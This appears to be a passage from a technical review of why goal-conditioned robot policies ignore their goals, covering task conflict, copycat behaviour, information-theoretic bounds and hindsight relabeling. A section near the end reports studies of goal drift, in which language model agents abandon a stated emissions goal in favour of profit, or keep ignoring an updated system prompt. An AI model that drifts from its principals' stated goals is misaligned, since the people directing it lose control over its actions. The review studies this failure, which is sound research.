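Yin and colleagues illustrate memorization with a network that sees a gray image of a rotated object and must predict its angle relative to that object's standard pose. The image of an unfamiliar object doesn't show which pose is standard, so the network has to infer it from D. But if training includes only a few objects, the network can learn to recognize each one and remember its standard pose. It will then do well on new images of those objects and fail on new objects. Testing on held-out images of familiar objects would not reveal the problem, just as testing on held-out demonstrations does not reveal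 that a policy infers its task from the scene.

Tasks are mutually exclusive if no single model can solve all of them without the task data. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, give the example of one task that labels dogs 0 and cats 1 and another that reverses the labels. A model given only a picture of a dog cannot be right on both tasks. Standard image-classification benchmarks for meta-learning create such conflicts by numbering the classes at random for each task. With five classes per task, each image is equally likely to get any of the five labels, so a network that ignores the task data is right 20% of the time. Only the task data can remove its log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the label.

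Rajendran and colleagues generalize this to any random key ε that changes the labels of a whole task. If each key gives an input a different label, the uncertainty about the label given the input rises by exactly H(ε), and the network must recover the key from D. In the pose problem, which has no class numbers to shuffle, adding one random offset to all the angles in a task has the same effect.

They also separated the effect of conflicting labels from that of task variety in an experiment on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Networks learned to distinguish five classes given one example of each, then had to do the same with new classes. When the training classes stayed in fixed groups of five and each kept the same number as its label, accuracy on new classes was 30%. Reshuffling the numbers within each group raised it to 43%, and also drawing new groups of classes raised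 it to 46%. Reshuffling accounted for 13 of the 16 points gained, even though it added no photographs or new comparisons between classes and only gave the same photograph different labels in different tasks.

Conflict is not always necessary, however. On Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters, Rajendran and colleagues' networks reached 98% even when the groups and numbers were fixed, as long as training stopped early enough. They suggest that enough training data can prevent memorization. Yin and colleagues' reason is that a network that memorizes must store the solution to every task in its weights, whereas one that reads D need not. Total diversity can therefore help by increasing how much a network must store to memorize the tasks. Reading the goal might be easier for a policy than storing the turns at 1,000 unrelated junctions. But if one camera angle or one object on the table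 predicts the task, as in many robot datasets, there is little to memorize.

### From task data to goals

The logic of mutual exclusion also applies to goals. If the demonstrations contain two goals that call for different actions in the same state, no policy can fit both without reading the goal. Shuffling does not work for instructions, because their meanings, unlike class numbers, are not arbitrary. Attaching the word "left" to right turns at random would remove the information the word carries. Yin and colleagues make a similar point about a system that suggests medication, where prescriptions cannot be assigned to symptoms at random. To create conflict for a robot, someone must demonstrate or synthesize a different behavior for each goal. Experimenters who train by trial and error can instead draw a new goal for every episode.

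Another difference is that shuffled labels create a conflict at every input, while goals conflict only at some moments. For example, in *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three VLAs on tasks in which an arm picks up one of four colored cubes and places it on one of four colored plates. The demonstrations covered only the four combinations with matching colors. At the start of a trial, four goals are possible, so the per-state diversity is 2 bits. Once the arm holds the blue cube, the goal is always the blue plate, so the diversity is zero.

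After ordinary fine-tuning, each model succeeded in at least 98.8% of simulated trials with matching colors and in at most 8.4% with the other twelve combinations. On a physical arm, π₀.₅ succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with matching colors and 9 of 60 with the others. In one failure, the instruction was to put the blue cube on the green plate, but the arm picked up the blue cube and put it on the blue plate. Counting tasks per initial scene would give this dataset 2 bits but would not reveal the step at which the policy stopped needing its instruction.

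Yang and colleagues then supplied the missing conflicts without collecting new demonstrations. They kept a recorded image, changed the instruction to an undemonstrated combination, and trained the network's response using a demonstration of the required step from elsewhere in the data. In simulation, π₀.₅'s success rate on the undemonstrated combinations rose from 1.9% to 84.2% with the same network architecture. On the physical arm, successful trials rose from 9 to 43 out of 60.

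### How fragmented data link goals to scenes

Xing and colleagues analyze datasets made up of separate collections. The simplest case has two sub-datasets of equal weight. Each has a factor u that matters for the task, such as the instruction, and a factor v that does not, such as the camera viewpoint. The two factors are independent within each sub-dataset, and no value of u or v appears in both sub-datasets.

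The entropy of u over the whole dataset is then 1 bit, for which sub-dataset an example comes from, plus the average entropy within the two, [H(u₁) + H(u₂)]/2. The same holds for v. Seeing the viewpoint reveals the sub-dataset and nothing more about the instruction, so I(u; v) is exactly 1 bit. Xing and colleagues divide this by the average of H(u) and H(v) and obtain a normalized information of

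4 / (C + 4), with C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂).

If each sub-dataset has one viewpoint and one instruction, C is 0 and the result is 1, so each factor completely determines the other. If each has two equally common viewpoints and two equally common instructions, C is 4 bits and the result is 0.5. Xing and colleagues conclude that diversity within sub-datasets weakens the false link between viewpoint and task.

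But the mutual information stays at 1 bit whatever C is, and the ratio falls only because the entropies in the denominator grow. Once the viewpoint is known, the remaining uncertainty about the instruction is H(u|v) = [H(u₁) + H(u₂)]/2, which depends on the variety of instructions and not on the variety of viewpoints. In the example with C = 4, it is 1 bit. If each sub-dataset instead had four equally common viewpoints and a single instruction, C would still be 4 and the ratio 0.5, but the viewpoint would determine the instruction completely. The number of goals within each sub-dataset is therefore a better guide than C to whether a policy will neglect its goal.

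A second result covers sub-datasets that share some values. It bounds the normalized information by 1 − C/(C + 4 − C_interleave), where C_interleave runs from 0 to 4 and measures how much of the data falls on shared values. If the sub-datasets share every value, the bound is zero. This holds when shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets, as the proof implicitly assumes, but not in general. Suppose 95% of the drives in one sub-dataset have the goal "left" and, independently, 95% have red walls, while the other sub-dataset has the goal "right" and blue walls at the same rates. Both goals and both colors occur in both sub-datasets, yet the normalized information between goal and color is about 0.55. Goal and appearance can therefore stay correlated despite a few shared examples if each sub-dataset is dominated by its own goal and appearance.

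### Experiments with fragmented data

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on LIBERO's Spatial tasks, in which a robot puts a bowl on a plate. They built two sub-datasets, each with its own range of camera angles and its own bowl positions, and tested the policies with the camera angles of one and the bowl positions of the other. They trained a vision-only policy and a small VLA called MiniVLA from scratch, and fine-tuned the pretrained π₀. Widening the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset or moving the two ranges closer together made the policies rely less on viewpoint. In some cases, policies went from relying on viewpoint completely and never succeeding to succeeding some of the time. Adding more bowl positions to each sub-dataset, with matching instructions, also helped the two models that receive language, but not the vision-only policy.

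These results support the general account, but they only indirectly test whether policies ignore the instruction. Xing and colleagues removed the second bowl from the scenes, so a policy could succeed by finding the remaining one without using the instruction. Widening the viewpoint ranges around fixed centers also brings the ranges closer together, so two properties of the data change at once. Every task had 200 demonstrations, so adding positions added data as well as goals.

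In one case from the same experiments, added diversity did harm. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each of ten tasks its own, MiniVLA's success on the reversed pairings fell to zero. If two viewpoints cover five tasks each, knowing the viewpoint leaves log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the task. With one viewpoint per task, it leaves none. This can also happen by accident during data collection. In one part of Open X-Embodiment, the background changed over time as people moved around the laboratory, and the task changed too, so the background became a clue to the task.

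The test on a physical arm is more directly relevant to instructions. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π₀ on two sub-datasets, each with one target object, one instruction and one camera position, and then gave it each instruction with the camera in the other position. People watched videos of the trials and scored each one 1 if the arm clearly did the task paired with that camera position in training, 0.5 if its behavior was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction. This shortcut score averaged 0.6, and the success rate was 0.2. After the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both camera positions, the shortcut score fell to 0 and the success rate rose to 0.75.

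With the new data, each camera position occurred with two instructions, so the viewpoint no longer determined the task. The policy improved even though no one had demonstrated the original objects from the opposite positions, which suggests that a policy can learn to use its instruction in some cases where it conflicts with the viewpoint and then do the same in others. That explanation assumes the third object was also on the table in the original demonstrations. Otherwise its presence alone would have identified the new task, and the improvement would have come from learning to ignore the viewpoint.

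The researchers also used a model to redraw every image from the other camera position, so that each viewpoint occurred with both original instructions. This lowered the shortcut score to 0.15 and raised success to 0.55. The differences between the three policies are large, but each figure comes from a small number of trials.

### Several instructions for one observation

CAST, the method of Glossop and colleagues, adds training examples that pair the same camera image with several instructions and a different action for each. At points where the robot in a recording could have done something else, a vision-language model proposes alternative instructions and a simple command for each, such as "turn left". A separate policy, trained to follow these simple commands, generates the matching actions.

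Glossop and colleagues tested this on a wheeled robot with 27 instructions, five trials each. The comparison policy trained on the same recordings, labeled with descriptions of what the robot had actually done. They report an improvement of 27%, but the trial counts they list give a larger one, with 68 successes in 135 trials for CAST and 23 for the comparison policy. The comparison policy did use language in some cases. It went to the requested side of a pillar in all ten trials, which would be very unlikely if it ignored the words "left" and "right". The CAST policy did so in two.

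The CAST tests on a robot arm come closer to isolating the cause, because they varied whether the scene revealed the task. With only the relevant objects on the table, the CAST policy succeeded in 35 of 60 trials and the comparison policy in 32. When the table also held other objects the arm could have used, the comparison policy fell to 19. The CAST policy's successes on individual tasks add up to 32, although the printed total is 35. In these cluttered scenes, the comparison policy put a mushroom on a plate in eight of ten trials when asked to, but never put it in the pot or on the cloth when asked, as if the plate were its default. The CAST policy succeeded in four trials with the plate, eight with the pot and two with the cloth.

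CAST helped mainly in scenes where several tasks were possible, which suggests that the policy had learned to use its instruction. If CAST had only made the arm more skillful, it should have helped in both kinds of scene. CAST also adds training examples and more varied wording, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of more goals per observation. Human judges rated about 70% of the synthetic navigation instructions as correct, so the benefit does not require clean labels.

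### How many conflict cases are enough?

In theory, any case where different goals require different actions pushes the policy to use its goal, but only weakly if such cases are rare. Experiments suggest that no single number of these cases is enough for every model. After fine-tuning on the same demonstrations from Guo and colleagues' benchmark, π₀.₅ completed 98.8% of the spatial tasks in familiar scenes, whereas OpenVLA-OFT completed 6.3%, the same rate as π₀.₅ without its instruction. The two models differ in both pretraining and design, so the comparison does not show what caused the gap.

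More data of the same kind has a limited effect. When Guo and colleagues doubled the demonstrations of each task from 25 to 50, the rate at which π₀.₅ chose the right target rose from 88.4% to 93.6% on familiar tasks and from 33.5% to 37.8% on new combinations of familiar words. The gap between the two remained about 55 points. *PerturBot* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning of π₀.₅ with training on deliberately perturbed data, using the same number of training steps. With eight times as many demonstrations, the success rate rose from 30% to 48% for ordinary fine-tuning and from 48% to 96% for training on perturbed data.

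None of these studies varies the share of conflict cases while holding the number of demonstrations fixed, which would be equivalent to moving c from 1 to 0.5 at the junction. Glossop and colleagues used one amount of synthetic data in each domain. Guo and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations, the wording of instructions and the length of training, but not the number of tasks per scene. Their measure also describes the initial scene, whereas Yang and colleagues showed that the diversity can vanish halfway through a task.

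The answer also depends on what the policy should learn from its goal. Training on sixteen tasks per scene taught π₀ to use its instruction, but largely as a label for a familiar movement. When Guo and colleagues swapped the objects' positions and kept the instruction the same, π₀'s rate of choosing the right target on the spatial tasks fell from 98.2% to 0%. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) trace this kind of shortcut to the opposite shortage, where each instruction appears with only a narrow range of movements.

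Chen and colleagues therefore add demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different actions in different scenes. On a physical arm, success at new object positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40, with 400 demonstrations in both cases. The scenes must look different enough for the policy to tell which action is right. When they mirrored simulated scenes from front to back, the correct action changed but the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. It recovered when they mirrored the scenes from left to right instead, or also shifted them.

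## Goals that can be inferred from history, and the copycat problem

In a scene that supports sixteen tasks, a policy depends on its goal only until the robot starts one of them. A policy that also receives a history, meaning earlier observations or actions, can often infer the current task from it and do without the goal for the rest of the trial. Engineers add histories because a single camera frame leaves out information such as the speed of the car ahead. But a history also lets a policy predict its next action from its last one. This is the copycat problem, which researchers first studied in policies that had no goal input.

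### Copying the last action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes for many steps, then applies the throttle, so a policy that repeats the previous action is wrong at only one step, when the light turns green. On the road, that policy would never set off. Wen, Lin and colleagues call this the copycat problem. Because the expert's actions are similar from step to step, a cloned policy that can recover past actions from its history learns to predict the next action from them. It can do this even if past actions are not an input, because two successive frames often show what the agent just did.

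One way to test for copying is to train a small network to predict an agent's next action from its nine previous actions alone. A lower error means that past actions predict the next one better. This test was run on experts and their clones in six simulated control tasks, mostly involving walking or running bodies. The clones saw the joint positions at the current and previous steps.

| Environment | Error on the expert's actions | Error on the clone's actions | Ratio | Clone's reward as a share of the expert's |
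|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.693 | 0.018 | 38.5 | 11% |
| Hopper | 0.0086 | 0.0011 | 8.0 | 16% |
| Walker2d | 0.0247 | 0.0046 | 5.4 | 24% |
| Reacher | 0.0000146 | 0.0000032 | 4.6 | (rewards are negative) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.0981 | 0.0297 | 3.3 | 61% |

The clone was more predictable than the expert in all five environments and in the sixth, Ant. Clones that were more predictable relative to their experts tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. The Ant clone was an exception, earning 75% of the expert's reward, a larger share than any in the table, although its actions were also much easier to predict than the expert's. The experts also received velocities and forces that the clones did not, so copying is probably not the only reason the clones did worse.

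Wen and colleagues then tried to reduce the copying directly. They trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to make this difficult while keeping the information that the previous action shares with the next. In Hopper, the resulting policy's error in predicting held-out expert actions was more than ten times the ordinary clone's (0.0095 against 0.0009), but it earned a reward of 683 against 293. Anyone choosing between the two by held-out error would have kept the policy with the lower reward.

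*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021), a follow-up by Wen, Lin and colleagues, explains when the training loss favors copying. Suppose a policy that relies only on past actions has a squared error of 1 on a fraction ε of the frames, such as the one where the light changes, and no error elsewhere, so its average error is ε. Suppose the policy that drives best has an average error E on the demonstrations, because they are noisy or the network can't fit them exactly. If E is greater than ε, the copying policy has the lower loss. The researchers acknowledge that this argument is not rigorous, because some other policy might drive well and still have a lower loss than copying.

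Researchers tested driving policies in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic. A policy that saw only the current frame and the car's speed completed 42.7% of its trips, while one that also saw earlier frames completed 33.0%. Without the speed, the single-frame policy completed 9.2% and the history policy 25.7%. The history helped when it supplied missing information but hurt when it mostly supplied past actions. The history policy's success rate rose to 43.4% with the speed and 36.8% without it when the loss gave more weight to frames where the expert's action changed unexpectedly.

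*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studies driving policies that also receive a command such as "turn left", so they are goal-conditioned. In its CARLA demonstrations, the squared change from one action to the next was below 0.001 at 68.8% of steps and at least 0.1 at only 9.0%. To test how much an ordinary behavior-cloned policy relied on its history, Chuang and colleagues replaced its past frames with copies of the current one, as if the car were standing still. In 40.88% of the cases where the car was moving and the policy had been about to drive on, it now stopped, though nothing in the scene called for stopping. A policy whose only information about the past came from features trained to predict changes in the action stopped in 16.18%. They did not change the command, so the test shows that history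 can override the current image, but not whether it can override a goal.

### Causal confusion and inertia

Copying is one form of causal confusion, a term that Wen and colleagues credit to a 2019 paper by Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine. A causally confused policy bases its actions on something that accompanied the expert's actions in the demonstrations but did not cause them, and it fails when its own behavior breaks the association. In the copycat problem, this misleading cue is always the previous action. A robot that turns according to the wall color instead of its goal is also causally confused by this definition.

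The experiments of de Haan and his coauthors also involved copying, because they induced confusion by adding the previous action to the observation. Their remedy was more general than that of Wen and colleagues. It trains a policy on many possible subsets of the inputs, then uses trials in the environment to find out which subset is right. Wen and colleagues knew in advance that the previous action was the source of the problem, so they could work from recorded demonstrations alone.

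The inertia problem is narrower still. Codevilla and different coauthors used the term in 2019 for cars driven by a cloned policy that stop, for instance at a red light, and do not start again.

### How much a full history leaves for the goal

Copying the last action makes a policy less responsive to its other inputs, including the goal. A history can also make the goal input unnecessary by revealing the goal. Xu and colleagues showed that the information shared between the action and the goal at a single step cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. With a full history, a similar limit applies to the whole trajectory.

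Let X_t be the full history at step t, meaning every state so far and every action before step t. Suppose that the goal G stays the same throughout. The chain rule for mutual information splits what a trajectory shows about the goal, beyond what the starting state S_0 shows, into a term for each action and a term for each new state:

I(G; trajectory | S_0) = Σ_t I(A_t; G | X_t) + Σ_t I(S_{t+1}; G | X_t, A_t).

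The left side is at most H(G|S_0), because a trajectory cannot remove more uncertainty about the goal than there was at the start. If the dynamics do not depend on the goal, the next state depends only on the history and the action, so all the terms for new states are zero. This leaves

Σ_t I(A_t; G | X_t) = I(G; trajectory | S_0) ≤ H(G|S_0).

Over T steps, the average action-goal information per step is therefore at most H(G|S_0)/T. The inequality holds even if the dynamics depend on the goal, because the terms for new states are never negative and so only use up part of the total. The dynamics would depend on the goal if, for example, an operator put milk in the fridge only for trials in which the robot had to fetch it. Opening the door would then reveal the goal.

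The limit applies to the total over all steps, and it doesn't grow with the length of the task. A single step can account for all of it. In a scene with sixteen equally common tasks, like those in the benchmark of Guo and colleagues, H(G|S_0) is 2.77 nats. If each demonstration lasts 300 steps, a policy with a full history gains at most 0.009 nats per step on average from its instruction. The incentive to read the goal can therefore be weak even when the data has many goals per scene.

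The limit applies only if the history contains past actions or observations that reveal those actions. A policy that sees only the last few steps may not be able to tell what it was doing, in which case the goal becomes informative again.

### A ten-step turn

Suppose turning at the junction with colored walls takes ten steps, each a movement left or right. Both goals are equally common at either wall color (c = 0.5), and the camera image does not show which way the robot has begun to turn.

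| Step of the turn | Gain from the goal without history (nats) | Gain from the goal with full history (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Each of steps 2 to 10 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Total | 6.93 | 0.693 |
| Average per step | 0.693 | 0.0693 |

The policy needs the goal at all ten steps if it can't see the history, but only at the first step if it can, because the movement so far shows the direction. With history, the total equals the limit, H(G|S_0). On recorded turns, a policy that sees the history but ignores the goal can predict the right movement at 95% of steps, since it has to guess only at the first, but when it drives by itself, it turns the wrong way half the time.

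The camera usually shows a turn in progress, and even a policy without a history can then infer the direction after the first step. Similarly, the arm that Yang and colleagues tested could infer the plate from the cube it held. The current state can therefore reveal past actions.

The goal matters more often when a policy predicts several future actions at once, as many recent robot policies do. If the policy predicts the next eight actions at every step, its prediction can include the choice of direction at the first step of the turn and at each of the seven steps before it, so the goal is informative at up to eight training steps instead of one. Predicting k actions at once raises the limit on the total by a factor of k.

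### When the goal changes partway

During training the history comes from the demonstrator, but at deployment it comes from the policy. Suppose the policy has learned to read the goal at the first step of the turn and to follow its history afterwards. It will obey any goal that a user sets before the junction. If the user changes the goal from "left" to "right" at step four, the robot keeps turning left, because every demonstration with three left movements in its history had the goal "left" and continued left. The goal does not affect the policy's actions from step two onwards, and an experimenter who swaps goals only before each trial will not notice.

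A policy may also fail to learn the first step of a turn, because that step contributes little to the loss. It then starts the turn in whatever direction training biased it toward and follows its own history from there. A slight bias at one step therefore determines the whole turn, which the robot may carry out smoothly.

Demonstrations in which the goal changes midway would give the policy a reason to keep reading the goal input. Suppose the goal flips with probability 0.05 before each of steps two to ten, and the demonstrator responds at once. The history then no longer determines the current goal, and reading the goal input gains 0.199 nats at each of those steps. The total gain over the turn rises from 0.693 to 2.48 nats. The limit of H(G|S_0) no longer applies, because the goal is no longer fixed within a trajectory.

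### Copying without inferring the goal, and the reverse

A policy can copy its previous action without inferring any goal, as the car does when it stays stopped at the green light. The simulated walkers had no goal to infer either. A driving policy may even follow its commands at every junction and copy only on the straight road between them, where every command calls for the same action.

A policy can also infer its goal from the past without repeating its last action. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a block starts on one of two sides of a table. The robot has to push the block to the center, move to a neutral position and then push the block back to where it started. Only the history shows which side that was. A policy that repeated its last action would never turn back, but most of the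 long-history policies that could push the block also chose the correct side. An input naming the side would be redundant for such a policy.

Changing the goal input while the robot waits at the neutral position would distinguish the two habits. A policy that relies on its memory of the block's starting side would still push the block to that side. A policy that only copies recent movements would have no movement toward a side to copy, so if it moved at all, it could go to the newly named side.

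### Do newer robot policies overuse the past?

Torne, Tang and colleagues repeated the predictability test on more recent robot policies in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025). They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before it, and divided its error on the expert's actions by its error on the policy's. A ratio above 1 indicates copying. On three simulated manipulation tasks, policies that predict a single action by regression scored above 1, as in the earlier work. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, scored far below 1. The researchers conclude that diffusion policies underuse the past.

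Their remedy, past-token prediction, trains the policy to output its past actions as well as its future ones. They tested it on physical robots in four tasks that require memory, such as counting scoops. Policies given no history succeeded in 15% of trials on average, and those trained with past-token prediction succeeded in 70%. Policies given a history but trained without past-token prediction almost always failed on three of the four tasks. The low ratio is weaker evidence than these results, because random sampling or clumsy control can also make actions hard to predict from earlier ones.

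Agarwal and colleagues trained nearly 200 diffusion policies and found that, with enough demonstrations and a suitable network, long histories do less harm than earlier work suggested. The transformer design that Torne and colleagues had used often failed in these tests, even in a larger version. Agarwal and colleagues also found that part of the gain credited to past-token prediction came from another step in the method, freezing an image encoder trained on short histories.

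With half the usual number of demonstrations, long histories still hurt on some tasks. On one task, with a single training run per setting, policies with longer histories had lower error on held-out demonstrations but also a lower success rate, as happens with copying. But in the block-pushing task, policies usually failed because they pushed badly, and seldom because they forgot the side. Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting, and note that nobody has rigorously tested whether causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

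These robots performed single tasks with no separate goal input, so the experiments bear on goals only indirectly. Many VLAs don't receive a history. Torne and colleagues count π₀ and OpenVLA among the policies whose designers left it out, partly because including it had tended to lower performance. When those models ignore instructions, they must therefore be inferring the task mainly from the current scene, including the position of the arm. Inferring the goal from recorded history would become a larger risk if designers gave robots longer memories.

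### Goal drift in language model agents

Long histories are already normal for language model agents, which use software tools to work through tasks in many steps. The goal is usually in the system prompt at the start of the input, and the record of what the agent does accumulates after it. Researchers call a gradual departure from the stated goal *goal drift*. Their experiments alter the inputs of models that are already trained. The resulting behavior resembles history-driven neglect of the goal, but the experiments do not show that training on redundant goals caused it.

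In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. They set the goal of minimizing carbon emissions in the system prompt, but instructed the agents to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted from the emissions goal afterwards, mostly by failing to sell the high-emission stocks they had bought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64 steps, or over 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps.

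To find what caused the drift, the researchers replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so the distance between the goal and the decision does not explain it alone. They then kept the messages sent to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. The more of these replies the history contained, the worse the agents did at their original goal. This suggests that agents continue the pattern of their own replies, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The stated goal still affected behavior, since a more emphatic system prompt sharply reduced drift in a separate test where messages urged the agent to abandon its goal.

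In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for the same copying behavior inside open models. As a model wrote a reply, it attended disproportionately to the words at the same positions in its earlier replies. As the history grew longer, attention to all earlier replies rose and attention to the system prompt fell. Averaged over eight kinds of task, Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 with its full history and 68.9 when the researchers periodically deleted most of it.

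They also fine-tuned the model to prefer the replies it gave with a short history to those it gave with a long one. Its attention to matching positions fell, and its score with the full history rose to 59.0. Training can therefore weaken the habit, but this doesn't show how the model acquired it. Ordinary training data is a plausible source. If an assistant's replies in a recorded conversation all follow the same instructions, the earlier replies reveal much of what the instructions require, and the chain-rule limit applies. Testing this would require training models on transcripts that differ only in how often the instructions change midway, which none of these studies does.

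*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same stock-trading simulation to test models released up to late 2025. Most resisted pressure to abandon their goal, but several drifted when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted. The paper also includes the closest parallel to changing a robot's goal halfway through a turn. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then edited its original system prompt to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change, and ran it for ten more steps.

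Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before it acts. The two models that did not switch may have failed to register the new prompt, or they may have treated the long record of profit-seeking as better evidence of what the user wanted. Menon and colleagues could not tell which. The cause is easier to test in a robot policy that keeps turning left, because an experimenter can repeat the trial with the new goal and a blank history.

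## Relabeled goals in offline data

A history reveals the goal through what the robot has already done. In recorded data, the goal can also depend on the current state, because people give commands that suit the scene and hindsight relabeling takes goals from whatever the robot did next. Relabeling also weakens the link between goal and action, since a state far ahead in a recording often reveals little about the current action. Zhou and colleagues call this an informational curse of horizon. They found that cloned policies trained on distant goals also get worse at reaching nearby ones.

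### How goals come to depend on the state

An operator looking at a table with soup, milk and butter on it will ask for one of those three. If a dataset covers 40 equally common objects, the uncertainty about the goal is ln 40 = 3.69 nats for someone who hasn't seen the table, and at most ln 3 = 1.10 nats for someone who has. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) write this dependence of the goal on the state as p(e | s), the distribution of commanded tasks e among visits to state s, in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*.

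This narrowing does little harm by itself, because nobody could carry out the missing commands. If operators ask for all three objects at similar tables, a policy still needs the command. But if they habitually ask for the nearest object, or put out only the object they are about to ask for, the table determines the goal and p(e | s) puts all its weight on one task.

Hindsight relabeling makes the goal depend on the state, because a state can serve as a goal at s only if some recording passed through s and reached it later. A commanded goal is given before the action and influences it, but a relabeled goal is a state reached after the action, so it carries information about the action only if the action had an effect that later actions did not erase. A long recording supplies many different goals for each of its states, so relabeled data can have high goal diversity per state even when a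 policy gains little from using the goal.

### Why distant goals carry less information

Let S_t be the state at step t, A_t the action taken there, and S_{t+k} the state k steps later, which relabeling uses as the goal. Zhou and colleagues assume that the demonstrator chooses each action from the current state alone. A_t can then affect later states only through the states in between, so for any longer distance k′ > k,

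I(A_t; S_{t+k} | S_t) − I(A_t; S_{t+k′} | S_t) = I(A_t; S_{t+k} | S_t, S_{t+k′}) ≥ 0.

The proof applies the chain rule, in both orders, to the information that two later states jointly carry about the action. The farther state adds nothing once the nearer one is known, but the nearer state may still add information when the farther one is known first. The amount it adds equals the difference between the information each state carries alone. This amount cannot be negative, so the information a later state carries about the action never grows with its distance k.

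It falls strictly when recordings that began with different actions merge, passing through different intermediate states before arriving at the same later one. Zhou and colleagues describe two common causes. A demonstrator may make a mistake and correct it, ending where a flawless run would have ended, or a task may allow its steps to be done in different orders that lead to the same result.

Suppose a demonstrator moves three blocks to marked places in random order. The first move is equally likely to be any of the three blocks, so it has an entropy of ln 3 ≈ 1.099 nats. The table shows how much a later state, used as the goal, reveals about that first move. The last column gives the squared total variation distance between the ideal cloned policy for that goal and a policy that picks a block at random. Total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the largest difference between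 the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of actions.

| Goal taken after | Blocks that could have gone first | Information about the first move (nats) | Squared distance from the goal-blind policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One placement | 1 | ln 3 = 1.099 | 0.444 |
| Two placements | 2 | ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.405 | 0.111 |
| Three placements | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A goal taken from the state after one placement identifies the block that moved first. A goal taken after two placements narrows the first block to the two in place. The finished arrangement is the same for all six orders, so it gives no information about the first move, and a policy is correct to ignore it when choosing that move. If relabeling picks one of the three distances at random, the goal carries 0.501 nats of information about the first move on average, less than half of what the goal after one placement carries.

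The assumption about the demonstrator matters because people usually have intentions that the recorded state does not show. Suppose drivers choose a lane at a toll plaza according to their destination, and all the lanes merge after the booths. You can't infer a driver's lane from a photograph taken a minute later, but one taken at the destination does help. In this case the more distant goal carries more information about the action, so the proposition may not hold exactly for data from human operators.

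### A bound on how much the policy can use the goal

Zhou and colleagues turn this into a limit on the policy that training aims for. Let β(a | s) be the goal-agnostic policy, which is the average behavior in the data at each state. The target policy π* takes the action probabilities in the relabeled data and multiplies them by exp(Q(s, a, g)/α). Q is a critic's estimate of how well action a serves goal g, and the temperature α sets how much the critic counts, with a high α meaning little. The bound is

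E[D_TV(π*, β)²] ≤ E[Δ_Q²] / (8α²) + I(A;G|S),

where D_TV is the total variation distance and Δ_Q is the gap between the critic's highest and lowest estimates at a given state and goal. The first term on the right is a value term, and the second is the action-goal information in the relabeled data.

The proof compares both π* and β with the action probabilities in the relabeled data. The distance from π* to these probabilities depends only on how strongly the critic reweights actions, and the distance from these probabilities to β depends only on the information. Behavior cloning has no critic, so only the information term applies, and the same steps give a limit half as large. For the three blocks, this limit is 0.549, 0.203 and 0, which is fairly close to the true distances in the table.

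Both terms shrink as goals get further away. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and the critic discounts rewards by 1% per step, wasting one step lowers the value by about 0.0090 when the goal is 10 steps away and 0.0013 when it is 200 steps away. For distant goals, the critic therefore assigns nearly the same value to good and bad actions.

The bound is an average over the goals used in training, so it can be small because most of those goals are distant. A small bound does not imply that a policy will neglect nearby goals, which may still require specific actions. Two other mechanisms could cause a policy to neglect them.

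Relabeling changes what the best cloned policy does because a relabeled goal does not come with its distance. The same state and goal can come from a direct trip or a long detour. Suppose that 20% of the examples with the goal "right corridor" at a junction come from robots that went straight there, always by turning right. The other 80% come from robots that wandered for hundreds of steps first, half of which began by turning left and half by turning right. The best cloned policy then turns right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, even though the corridor is next to the robot. Zhou and colleagues' derivation includes this loss as a separate term, I(A;K|S,G), where K is the distance to the goal. The term is the extra information that the distance gives about the action when the state and goal are already known.

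In the second mechanism, the network uses one set of weights for every goal, so if only the state helps it fit most examples, it may learn to rely on the state for all goals. Explaining why a policy ignores a redundant goal requires the same assumption about training. The experiments below measure the two mechanisms together.

### Testing policies on nearby goals only

Ordinary benchmarks cannot show whether a policy fails because distant goals are hard to reach or because it has stopped using its goal. Distant goals require longer sequences of correct actions, and a policy tested on them must also be trained on them so that the test goals resemble its training goals. Zhou and colleagues separated the two causes of failure with an oracle planner, which gives the policy a series of optimal subgoals, each a fixed number of steps ahead. The overall task stays the same, but the policy only has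 to reach nearby subgoals. The researchers then varied only how distant the goals were in training.

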